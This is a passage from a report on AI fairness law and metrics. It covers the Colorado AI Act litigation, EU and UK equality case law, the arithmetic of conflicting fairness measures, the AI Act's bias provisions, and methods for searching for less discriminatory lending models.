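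The government can partly answer this, because a company cannot know in advance which disparities a court will find unlawful, so a cautious one may try to remove them all. Lipton and colleagues' results also give the argument some technical support, since a model that never receives the attribute can still be trained to favour a group through proxies. But this shows only that companies might respond to the duty unlawfully, not that they must. The Supreme Court accepted a similar risk in its 2015 housing case, where it kept disparate impact liability but limited it.

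The claim about the exemption seems stronger, though the exemption was narrower than the government suggested. It covered AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, such as by advertising a job more widely. But for a lender, expanding the pool of customers could also mean approving more applicants, and a court might well have objected to that.

No judge has ruled on any of this, and the case is still open. On 27 April, with both sides' agreement, the court suspended enforcement of the act and of any law replacing it that year. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general may not pursue violations that occur before the court decides that request or within 14 days afterward. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on the rules for 26 October. By mid-November the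 docket showed no request for an injunction.

The courts may never rule on the equal protection claims. The replacement law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), no longer contains the duty they challenge. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, says the change may make some or all of the claims moot. An opinion piece in Yellow Scene, a local magazine, argues that xAI's free speech claim is now stronger because the new law consists mostly of duties to inform consumers.

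### *Test-Achats* and the limits of accuracy in Europe

EU law is at least as strict about using a protected attribute as an input. The 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing a difference in risk. In 2011, after a challenge by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. Without disputing the statistics, the court held that an exemption with no time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal premiums and was incompatible with the equality of men and women under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

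Insurers could therefore no longer charge a young woman less for car insurance on the grounds that women have fewer accidents. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment said that insurers may still collect and use data on sex for other purposes, such as calculating their reserves, as long as individuals' premiums do not differ as a result. Insurers may also use a factor correlated with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. The Commission's example is engine size, since larger engines increase risk whoever drives.

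Testing a model is clearly compatible with the ban on direct discrimination. Using sex or ethnicity in training to find and remove an unjustified disadvantage is also compatible in principle. Under indirect discrimination law, an organisation is expected to look for a less harmful method, and it would be odd if that search were itself direct discrimination. But *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters, leaves some doubt, because an applicant who loses out could argue that the developer retrained the model for reasons relating to ethnic origin. The developer could reply that it did so to remove a disadvantage, not to impose one. The Court of Justice has not considered such a model.

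### Positive action

An organisation that wants to go further and favour a disadvantaged group has to rely on positive action. The equality directives let member states keep or adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. The Court of Justice has worked out the limits mainly in cases about women in public employment:

| Case | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
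| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic priority for a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to the man tip the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Guaranteed interviews for qualified women where women are underrepresented | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Preference for a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man, unless the difference is too great | Unlawful |

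Group-specific thresholds in a hiring model would usually fail these tests. They favour people with lower scores, as in *Abrahamsson*, and they apply automatically, as in *Kalanke*. An employer could argue that the scores understate women's merit, so that a woman with 65 points is as well qualified as a man with 70. The employer would need good evidence for this, and someone would still have to consider each man's individual circumstances. *Badeck* allows more leeway when a model only decides whom to interview, because an interview gives a candidate only a chance of getting the job.

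Britain's Equality Act also allows employers to favour a candidate from an underrepresented group only as a tie-break between equally qualified people, and not as a general policy. In *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), the force had treated all 127 candidates who passed its interview as equally qualified, then preferred those from underrepresented groups. An employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man. An employer would run the same risk if it reduced detailed scores to pass or fail and then used ethnicity to choose among those who passed.

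### Does "correction" in Article 4a cover live decisions?

Even if equality law allowed group-specific thresholds, an organisation that based them on ethnicity would also need legal permission to process ethnicity data. It would probably rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, which covers the detection and correction of bias.

Correction must include changes during development, such as rebalancing the training data or retraining the model, because the article refers to developers' duty to take measures against bias in their data sets. It is much less clear whether correction includes using ethnicity in every decision. An organisation has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, but a lender with a separate threshold for each ethnic group would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. The lender would also have to explain why retraining, which requires data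 on a sample of people for a limited time, was not enough.

Article 4a is better read as covering development and repeated corrections, not individual decisions, though no court has confirmed this. A lender could object that it corrects the bias anew in each decision and deletes the applicant's ethnicity straight afterwards, and that the article also covers deployers. These points support testing and retraining a system already in use, but they do not make it strictly necessary to use ethnicity in live decisions.

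A wider reading of Article 4a would not make the thresholds lawful either, because the article creates no exception to the equality directives. Britain's data protection condition for equality monitoring rules out any use of the data in live decisions.

### The four uses compared

The rules on age and disability are looser. American lenders may use age in a statistically sound credit score if they do not count it against applicants aged 62 or over, and US law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. EU law allows justified differences by age at work. Both the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Equality Act let employers treat disabled people more favourably than others. The table therefore covers only sex and ethnicity, in hiring and lending:

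| Use of sex or ethnicity | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shaping training | Disputed | Disputed, but probably allowed to remove an unjustified disadvantage | Disputed, but probably allowed to remove an unjustified disadvantage |
| Group-specific thresholds | Forbidden, apart from some physical tests | Forbidden, apart from narrow positive action | Forbidden, apart from narrow positive action |
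| Input to individual decisions | Forbidden in general, though Hellman disputes this for some uses | Forbidden, apart from narrow positive action | Forbidden, apart from narrow positive action |

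## Which definition of fairness does the law require?

In most cases the law doesn't require any particular definition of fairness. Discrimination law in the EU, the UK and the US determines which disparities an organisation may have to justify, but it doesn't generally require developers to equalise approval rates, error rates or predictive values. The EU's AI Act doesn't either. Developers still have to choose among these measures, because they conflict when groups repay loans at different rates.

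### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who would repay, and N the number of applicants. With a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR, the lender makes TPR × p × N good loans and FPR × (1 − p) × N bad ones. If the predictive value is PPV, the ratio of bad loans to good ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore:

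[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging this gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied to scores that predict reoffending:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

It holds for both groups in the lending example:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | TPR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 83.6% | 21.7% |
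| Group B | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 72% | 8% |

Because the predictive values are equal but the repayment rates are not, the groups can have the same true positive rate or the same false positive rate, but not both, unless the lender makes no bad loans or no good ones. If the lender found a model that approved 83.6% of group B's repayers while 90% of its loans to the group were still good, equal opportunity and predictive parity would both hold. Equalised odds would fail, because group B's false positive rate would be 9.3%, against 21.7% in group A.

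Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The score had roughly equal predictive value for both groups at the cut-offs in dispute. Under these conditions, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica and the score's maker therefore both described the same data correctly.

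The arithmetic shows that the measures conflict for a given set of recorded outcomes, but it does not show that those records are accurate. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, as Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, so part of a difference in recorded reoffending may come from policing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which applies before anyone chooses a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

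- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the lender can predict perfectly who will repay. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its repayment rate, which is 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If repayers have the same average score, y, in both groups, and non-repayers have the same average score, x, then 0.7y + 0.3x = 0.7 and 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

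Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, either prediction must be nearly perfect or the repayment rates must be nearly equal. The result doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a loan officer who estimates risk by hand.

Demographic parity also conflicts with other definitions of fairness. If both groups had the same true and false positive rates, the lender would approve about 53% of group B and 65% of group A, because fewer people in group B would repay. Raising group B's approval rate to 65% would require 650 loans, but only 500 people in the group would repay, so even a perfect model's predictive value for group B could be no higher than 77%.

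### Approving 120 more people

Suppose the lender approves 120 more people in group B, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and 72 of them repay. Nothing changes for group A:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 650 | 400 | 520 |
| Approval rate | 65% | 40% | 52% |
| Ratio to group A's rate | | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 83.6% | 72% | 86.4% |
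| False positive rate | 21.7% | 8% | 17.6% |
| Predictive value | 90% | 90% | 83.1% |

The true positive rates now nearly match, and creditworthy applicants in group B are slightly more likely to get a loan than those in group A. The false positive rates are also closer. But predictive parity, the only measure the lender originally met, no longer holds, because the share of bad loans in group B has risen from 10% to almost 17%.

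The lender generally couldn't produce these figures by lowering the cut-off for group B alone, since that would usually be direct discrimination. It might get close to them with a new model applied to everyone, such as one that used rent payments as well as credit history.

### Matching legal tests to measures

Each legal test asks about some of these quantities, but none corresponds exactly to a fairness measure:

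| Legal test | What the court or agency looks at | Closest measure | Does the law fix a value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment | Whether the protected attribute led to worse treatment of a person | Individual fairness | No group statistic |
| First stage of indirect discrimination or disparate impact | Whether a practice puts a group at a disadvantage | Demographic parity | No, though US agencies use the four-fifths rule as a guide |
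| Justification, or business necessity | Whether the score serves a legitimate purpose | Predictive value | No |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Whether another practice would work as well with a smaller disparity | Whichever measure established the disparity | No |

Demographic parity is closest to the first stage, but only in that a claimant can show unequal selection rates without knowing who deserved to be selected. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) stress that selection rates alone neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. For example, a lender with equal rates may still have rejected a particular applicant because of her ethnicity.

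Predictive parity is more useful to the lender at the justification stage. If approved applicants repay equally often in both groups, that is some evidence that the score means the same thing for each group. It doesn't show that the lender needs the score or that no better one exists, and it shows nothing about the people the lender refused.

Equal opportunity fits cases where the court compares only qualified people. None of these tests requires equalised odds, but it can still matter as evidence, particularly when being selected is a burden. For example, if a benefits agency uses a model to choose whom to investigate for fraud, a high false positive rate for one group means that more of that group's honest claimants are investigated.

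### How European courts have compared groups

The Court of Justice has never settled on a single measure, which makes it difficult to use one in European cases. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviewed decisions by the Court and by national courts, and found that courts often relied on common sense instead of statistics. When courts did compare numbers, they used two different tests.

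One test is whether the protected group makes up a larger share of the people who lose out than of the people who benefit. In the lending example, group B makes up 63% of refused applicants and 38% of approved ones, so it is at a disadvantage. Comparing approval rates always gives the same answer about which group does worse.

Under the other test, which Wachter and colleagues call "negative dominance", a protected group is disadvantaged if it makes up most of the people who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. Group B meets this test too, but only because it is large. If only 100 of its members applied and the lender still approved 40% of them, they would make up 60 of 410 refusals, or 15%. Group B would then not count as disadvantaged under this test, even though each applicant's chance of approval would be the same.

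Wachter and colleagues explain that this test developed in cases about women, who make up about half the population, and that it gives minorities less protection because they are minorities. They urge courts to abandon the test. Their argument is convincing, at least for ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, where the protected group is usually small.

### Conditional demographic disparity

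Wachter and colleagues propose that courts and developers use a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It makes the same comparison of shares, but separately for people who are alike in some relevant respect R, such as income. There is a conditional disparity if

D_R > A_R

where D_R is the protected group's share of the people with characteristic R who lose out, and A_R is its share of those with R who benefit.

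Suppose the lender divides its applicants into high and low earners. It approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Group B's share of approved | Group B's share of refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 560 of 700 | 160 of 200 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Low earners | 90 of 300 | 240 of 800 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All applicants | 650 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 38.1% | 63.2% |

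The 25-point gap disappears among applicants at the same income level. It arises because 70% of group A's applicants have high incomes, compared with 20% of group B's.

Statisticians used this kind of comparison long before machine learning. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, worried that its graduate admissions were biased, because it admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants but only 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Researchers found no department with a significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In figures for six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. Averaging these percentages across departments, weighted by number of applicants, gives 40% and 42%, a small difference in women's favour.

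Wachter and colleagues want the measure used to report the size of a disparity, leaving a judge to weigh it against the lender's reasons and reach a verdict. They also warn against searching every combination of characteristics for a disparity, because even an unbiased system will seem biased for some combinations by chance.

### Who decides that income is a legitimate condition?

There is a good case for holding income fixed, because it affects whether someone can afford a loan and EU consumer credit law expects lenders to consider it. But group B's incomes might be lower because employers discriminate against its members, and the comparison would then treat the result of that discrimination as a neutral fact about the applicants. The lender's decisions would not necessarily be unlawful, since the lender didn't set the applicants' wages, but a court would need to know the overall gap as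 well as the gap adjusted for income.

Other conditions are much harder to defend. The lender described earlier, which approved everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one, had a 40-point gap between the groups, but an auditor who held neighbourhood fixed would find no gap. Grazioso and colleagues point out that conditioning on a proxy can hide a disparity, and they compare the choice of conditions to the legal question of justification.

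That comparison matters because the organisation normally has to justify a disadvantage. If the lender reports only figures that hold income fixed, it treats its use of income as justified before proving that it is. A claimant might then fail at the first stage, even if the lender relied on income far more than it needed to.

A lender could also manipulate the details of an audit. It could try ten boundaries between high and low earners and report the one that made the gap smallest. It could also choose which outcomes to count. Grazioso and colleagues point out that many real decisions have more than two outcomes, and that merging some of them can conceal a disparity. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of each group, but charges most of group A's borrowers its normal rate and most of group B's a much higher one. An audit that counts both rates as "approved" would show no difference between the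 groups.

Wachter and colleagues argue that only courts, regulators and legislators have the democratic legitimacy to choose the conditions and decide how large a gap is too large. But in practice the developer chooses first, when designing the audit, and a court reviews the choice only if someone sues. The best protection against a misleading choice is to report the overall gap alongside every adjusted one and to explain why each condition is relevant.

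### What the AI Act says about bias and metrics

The AI Act is the most technical of the laws discussed here, but it doesn't specify which fairness measure to use either. Article 10(2)(f) requires data sets to be examined for biases, including those likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and point (g) requires "appropriate measures" against them. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July 2026 amendments left the main wording on bias unchanged. The act does not define bias, and its reference to prohibited discrimination leads back to the equality directives, which don't specify a fairness measure.

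It is also unclear whether Article 10 covers a model's decisions at all. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) reads points (f) and (g) strictly and concludes that they concern only a system's input data. Measures such as equal opportunity compare outputs, so on this reading they do not apply directly. Article 15(4) does regulate biased outputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after launch and might learn from their own biased outputs.

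Meding's reading fits the wording, but a provider still has to test outputs. A developer can hardly tell whether a bias in the data is likely to lead to discrimination without seeing the model's outputs. Article 9 also requires the provider to identify and reduce the foreseeable risks that the whole system poses to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.

Experiments suggest that checking only the composition of the data would miss much of the problem. Article 10(3) requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative", including, where relevant, of the groups on which the system will be used. Ceccon and colleagues took seven data sets and removed records of disadvantaged groups, changed favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened proxies. Biased outcomes combined with proxies could do far more harm than missing records, which did less harm than researchers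 had generally assumed. A provider that balanced the number of men and women in its data could therefore still produce a discriminatory model.

Article 9(8) comes closest to requiring a fairness statistic. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the article doesn't specify any metrics or thresholds or mention fairness. The lender in the example could decide before testing that the predictive values for two ethnic groups must be within two percentage points of each other. It would pass easily, despite the 25-point gap in its approval rates. If it applied the same threshold to true positive rates instead, it would fail, because the gap in those rates exceeds the threshold by almost ten points.

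Requiring a provider to specify its metric in advance prevents it from testing ten measures and then claiming that it had always intended to use the one with the best result, but the provider can still choose a convenient measure at the start. A regulator could object that predictive parity is not appropriate for a lending system, or that the bank overlooked a risk to fundamental rights, but would need to explain why.

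Other provisions make the choice more visible. The technical documentation must include the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Article 13 requires the system's instructions to describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". An employer buying a hiring model could use these documents to see which measure the vendor chose, and ask for others.

### What the European standards add

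The act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities initially assume it has met the requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard.

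The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists it in *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) with the date November 2026. It covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices such as the choice of algorithm, so its scope is broader than a strict reading of Article 10.

The scope also includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", but it doesn't name a fairness measure or a threshold. This wording could let a provider choose which biases it has to address. A bank whose specification required only predictive parity might argue that unequal approval rates were not "unwanted". That argument should fail where the rates amount to unlawful discrimination, because the presumption of conformity concerns the AI Act and gives no defence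 under the equality directives.

Two older documents can help developers in the meantime. A technical report describes ways to measure bias (Genorma, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, 2023), and a specification covers how to reduce it in models that classify people or predict a number (Genorma, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024*, 2024). Both are technical guidance and give no presumption of conformity. *Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to go much further on matters of fundamental rights.

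The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, not bias. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the standard's publication in the Official Journal on 19 October. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that a draft standard on risk management, which should help providers apply Article 9, had gone to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry.

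The bias standard seems unlikely to set a general limit on disparities. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that common thresholds for accuracy are hard to set because AI systems have so many different uses and experts agree so little about acceptable error rates. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to fairness. A standard is more likely to specify how providers should select, justify and record a measure.

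The procedure for adopting standards matters too, because a definition of bias in a harmonised standard would influence thousands of decisions. To speed up the work on AI, the standards bodies decided in 2025 that a standard could skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the enquiry would then be addressed in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, a civil rights group that objected to its definition might have to wait until the second edition for a response. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

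### Rules that do name a statistic

A few rules are more specific. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, and New York City requires audits of hiring tools to report similar ratios but sets no minimum ratio. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 sets a threshold for pay gaps, and it applies whether a manager or an algorithm decides the pay. If a larger employer's pay reports show a gap of at least 5% between men's and women's average pay in any category of workers, the employer must justify the gap with objective criteria or remedy it within six months. If it does neither, it must carry out a pay assessment with workers' representatives.

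All these rules use outcomes that an organisation can observe, such as who got the job or how much someone earns, so nobody has to estimate how many rejected applicants would have succeeded. The numbers can prompt publication, investigation or a demand for reasons, but they do not settle whether discrimination occurred. The pay directive shows that EU law can set a numerical threshold for equality while still letting employers justify a difference and courts assess that justification.

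### Should developers have the choice?

The best reason to leave the choice open is that different decisions can do different kinds of harm. Chouldechova suggests that equal selection rates may be a sensible aim in hiring, but finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in women. A tool that diagnoses it equally often in men and women must misdiagnose some of them. A city that uses a model to select benefit claims for investigation, as Amsterdam did in a trial, has to worry about different errors than a bank does.

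Fairness tests also improve over time. Unlike the four-fifths rule of 1978, the tests that Ferrara proposes adapt to group size and show when there are too few people to reach a conclusion. A law that prescribed a detailed formula would probably prevent organisations from adopting such improvements, or at least make them run the old test as well.

But developers have an interest in the answer. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which someone picks whichever metric makes a system look fair. The lender could do this using only true figures. Before it approved the 120 extra applicants, it could advertise perfect predictive parity, and afterwards it could advertise nearly equal opportunity. The public would not learn in either case which measure looked worse.

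The lack of a rule also causes problems for honest developers. Ceccon and colleagues note that vague requirements give developers flexibility but leave them unsure what lawful bias management involves. A small company may spend a lot on an audit and still not know whether a court will accept its fairness measure. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls the absence of specific metrics a critical gap and proposes a standard framework. However, its list of criteria includes both demographic parity and equalised odds, and no useful model can satisfy both when repayment rates differ between groups, so a framework would need to set out which takes priority.

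Choosing between predictive parity and equal opportunity is partly a political decision, because it divides the harm from mistakes between a lender and different groups of applicants, so it also matters who makes it. Katyal, in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, compares private AI systems to legislatures that neglect minorities. People affected by a bank's model have even less say in its design than a minority has in a legislature. American courts have traditionally examined laws more closely when a minority cannot protect itself through politics, and Katyal argues that some similar outside review should apply to metrics that reflect unequal opportunity.

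These arguments support standard reporting requirements more than a single measure that every system must satisfy. A regulator could require a lender to publish approval rates and predictive values for each group, with estimated true and false positive rates where the data allow. The lender would report these figures for all applicants and again within income bands that the regulator chooses. It could still argue that one figure mattered most, but it could not leave out the others. Wachter and colleagues similarly propose a common set of evidence that judges would be free to interpret.

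Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that often only the organisations themselves will have the data and expertise to produce the reported statistics, so an outsider may be unable to check them. A regulator might also pick poor income bands, but its choice would at least be public and the same for every lender.

Until a regulator does this, organisations have to write their own requirements. Ramadan and colleagues give a bad example, in which a loan system should treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". Nobody could test that, because it doesn't define fair treatment or specify which financial facts the lender may use. They say a usable requirement identifies the people to protect, the protected attributes, the variables whose use is justified despite their effects, and the notion of fairness. For the lender, it might read: "Among applicants in the same income band,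 approval rates for any two ethnic groups with at least 500 applicants each will differ by no more than five percentage points. We will also report the difference for all applicants." A court could still reject the income bands or the five-point limit, but it would know what the lender had decided.

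## How much accuracy must be given up to reduce a disparity?

Once a lender shows that its model serves a legitimate purpose, the legal question is whether another model would serve that purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The answer depends on whether performance is measured by accuracy or by profit. For example, the change that approved 120 more people in group B, of whom 72 repaid, raises the share of applicants the lender classifies correctly from 82% to 83.2%. But *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses a rule of thumb that it takes three good loans to make up for one default. By that rule, the 72 good loans offset only 24 of the 48 defaults, and the lender's profit falls by about 11%.

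### Many models with similar accuracy

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that narrowing a gap need not reduce accuracy, because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. This property, called model multiplicity, contradicts the common assumption that a prediction problem has one best solution. For example, two lending models can each misclassify 360 of 2,000 applicants without misclassifying the same 360. If one makes more of its mistakes by refusing creditworthy people in group B, its approval gap will be larger.

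Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists. A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find it, because each choice of data, variables and method rules out some models before anyone compares their disparities. Rejected applicants are even less likely to find it. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require organisations to search for less discriminatory algorithms before they deploy a model. No court had considered such a duty when they wrote.

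*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) discusses an uncomfortable consequence of multiplicity, which is that an applicant's refusal is partly a matter of luck if an equally accurate model would have approved her. But this also supports Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to one particular version of a model.

### How to search, and when to stop

A basic search has five steps:

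1. Choose the measures of performance and disparity, and fix the largest loss of performance that is acceptable.
2. Train many candidate models, for example by changing the random seed, resampling the data or dropping a variable.
3. Measure each candidate on data that played no part in training, and discard those that lose too much performance.
4. Pick the remaining candidate with the smallest gap.
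5. Compare that candidate with the original model on fresh data that nobody has used so far.

The last step matters because the model that scores best out of many candidates has usually been lucky. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone moves a measured gap by about 2 points. If 100 candidate models all had a true gap of 25 points and their errors were independent, the best would appear to have a gap of less than 20. Real candidates are tested on the same people, so their errors are correlated and the best one's gap is understated by a smaller amount.

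Critics object that such a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. Suppose a lender has trained t models and the smallest gap so far is G. Under certain statistical assumptions, and except with a small probability δ, the average improvement from training one more model is at most:

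G × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The bracketed term is an upper limit on the probability that another model would beat the best so far. Any improvement could be at most G, because the gap cannot fall below zero. With a gap of 20 points and δ at 5%, the limit on the expected improvement is 1.5 points after 100 models and 0.2 points after 1,000. The lender stops when this limit falls below the improvement that would justify the cost of another model.

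In their experiments the gains shrank sooner, and after about 60 models each further one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Training about 4 million models cost roughly $165, although these were small models trained on samples of 3,000 records. The rule covers only repetitions of one training procedure, so a lender that has reached the rule's limit might still do better with different data.

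### Results that fail on new applicants

Gillis and colleagues searched more systematically, using an optimisation program to find the linear model with the smallest difference between groups in false negative rates, the share of good borrowers refused. Linear models add up weighted variables and compare the total with a cut-off. Neither the overall false negative rate nor the overall false positive rate could rise, except by up to half a percentage point when the original model was not linear. The program also calculates the smallest gap that any linear model could achieve, so it can sometimes prove that no better linear model exists.

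They ran 18 audits on three datasets, with two types of original model and three market scenarios. These are the results for linear originals in the standard scenario:

| Dataset and groups | Gap on search data | Gap on fresh data | False negative rate on fresh data | False positive rate on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data, short or long credit history | 13.9% to 3.3% | 10.2% to 2.3% | 51.2% to 52.1% | 11.6% to 12.6% |
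| German credit data, men and women | 12.3% to 0% | 6.9% to 4.7% | 42.4% to 20.9% | 34.4% to 62.3% |
| Income data, men and women | 0.9% to 0% | 4.7% to 4.3% | 84.1% to 82.8% | 1.2% to 1.1% |

The search found an alternative in all 18 audits, and the gap was still smaller on fresh data in 15. But the alternative stayed within both error limits on fresh data in at most three audits, all of them on income data. Usually it had become more lenient, refusing fewer good borrowers but approving more bad ones. On the German data, where each of the two test sets had only 200 people, it approved nearly twice as many of the applicants who would default.

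Hindsight can make an alternative rule look better in court than it would be for future applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for the next applicant. They therefore propose that a rule should qualify as a less discriminatory alternative only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. A claimant's complicated neural network would not qualify merely because it outperforms a simple model on data both sides have already seen.

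A careful search can also miss the least discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues trained up to 100 versions of a model and picked the one with the smallest gap. On income data, this model also had the smallest gap on fresh data in 30% to 73% of trials, depending on the method. On German credit data, it did so in fewer than 2% of trials. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing the lender for that.

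Computational difficulty is a weaker excuse. Laufer and colleagues show that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close as it liked to the least discriminatory model, although they also prove that finding that model exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

### How large is the trade-off?

Some trade-off is unavoidable if the aim is equal approval rates. In the lending example, a perfect predictor would approve 70% of group A and 50% of group B. Equalizing those rates requires at least 200 wrong decisions out of 2,000, so no rule with equal approval rates can be more than 90% accurate. The lender's model is only 82% accurate, so this limit does not prevent it from closing the gap without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues find that such limits rarely matter in practice, because they apply only at very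 high accuracy. But even if a better rule is mathematically possible, the lender may not have the data to find it.

Several experiments reduced disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy. When Hays and colleagues retrained models on income, employment and mortgage data, the disparities often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy mostly varied by less than 5. Choosing the model with the smallest disparity usually meant giving up little accuracy. In one of Laufer and colleagues' tests, on a random forest model, searching for a less disparate model reduced the disparity by about 1 point and also improved performance.

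Other studies found a real trade-off. Hays and colleagues report that, for random forests on mortgage data, the model with the smallest gap might be about 5% less accurate. Laufer and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for credit scores, on income data and reduced the gap by 1.7 points, but their performance measure fell by 1.9 points. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated in 2017 that detaining equal shares of Black and white defendants before trial in Broward County would increase violent crime by 9%, compared with the rule that best protected public safety.

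These results are compatible. In the studies that found little loss of accuracy, researchers mostly chose among models that developers could have trained anyway, and accepted whatever reduction in disparity they found. The Broward County study required complete equality and compared the result with the best possible rule. The first reductions in a disparity are therefore likely to require little loss of accuracy, especially if nobody has looked for them before, while removing the last of the disparity can require a large loss.

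### The tolerances lenders use

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in American fair lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, for *The Fair Lending Model*. Most of those who described a search for a fairer model said they mainly dropped one variable at a time and retrained the model. A few described training thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the original model's.

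The tolerance for lost accuracy was nearly always ad hoc, and often close to zero. One interviewee said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. That is a good question, but the two losses differ because a model that starts out weaker may still decline later.

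*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that recur in practice. Some institutions accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the original. Some accept one whose performance falls within the statistical uncertainty of the original's, and others accept one that still outperforms an earlier version of their system.

### The Upstart monitorship

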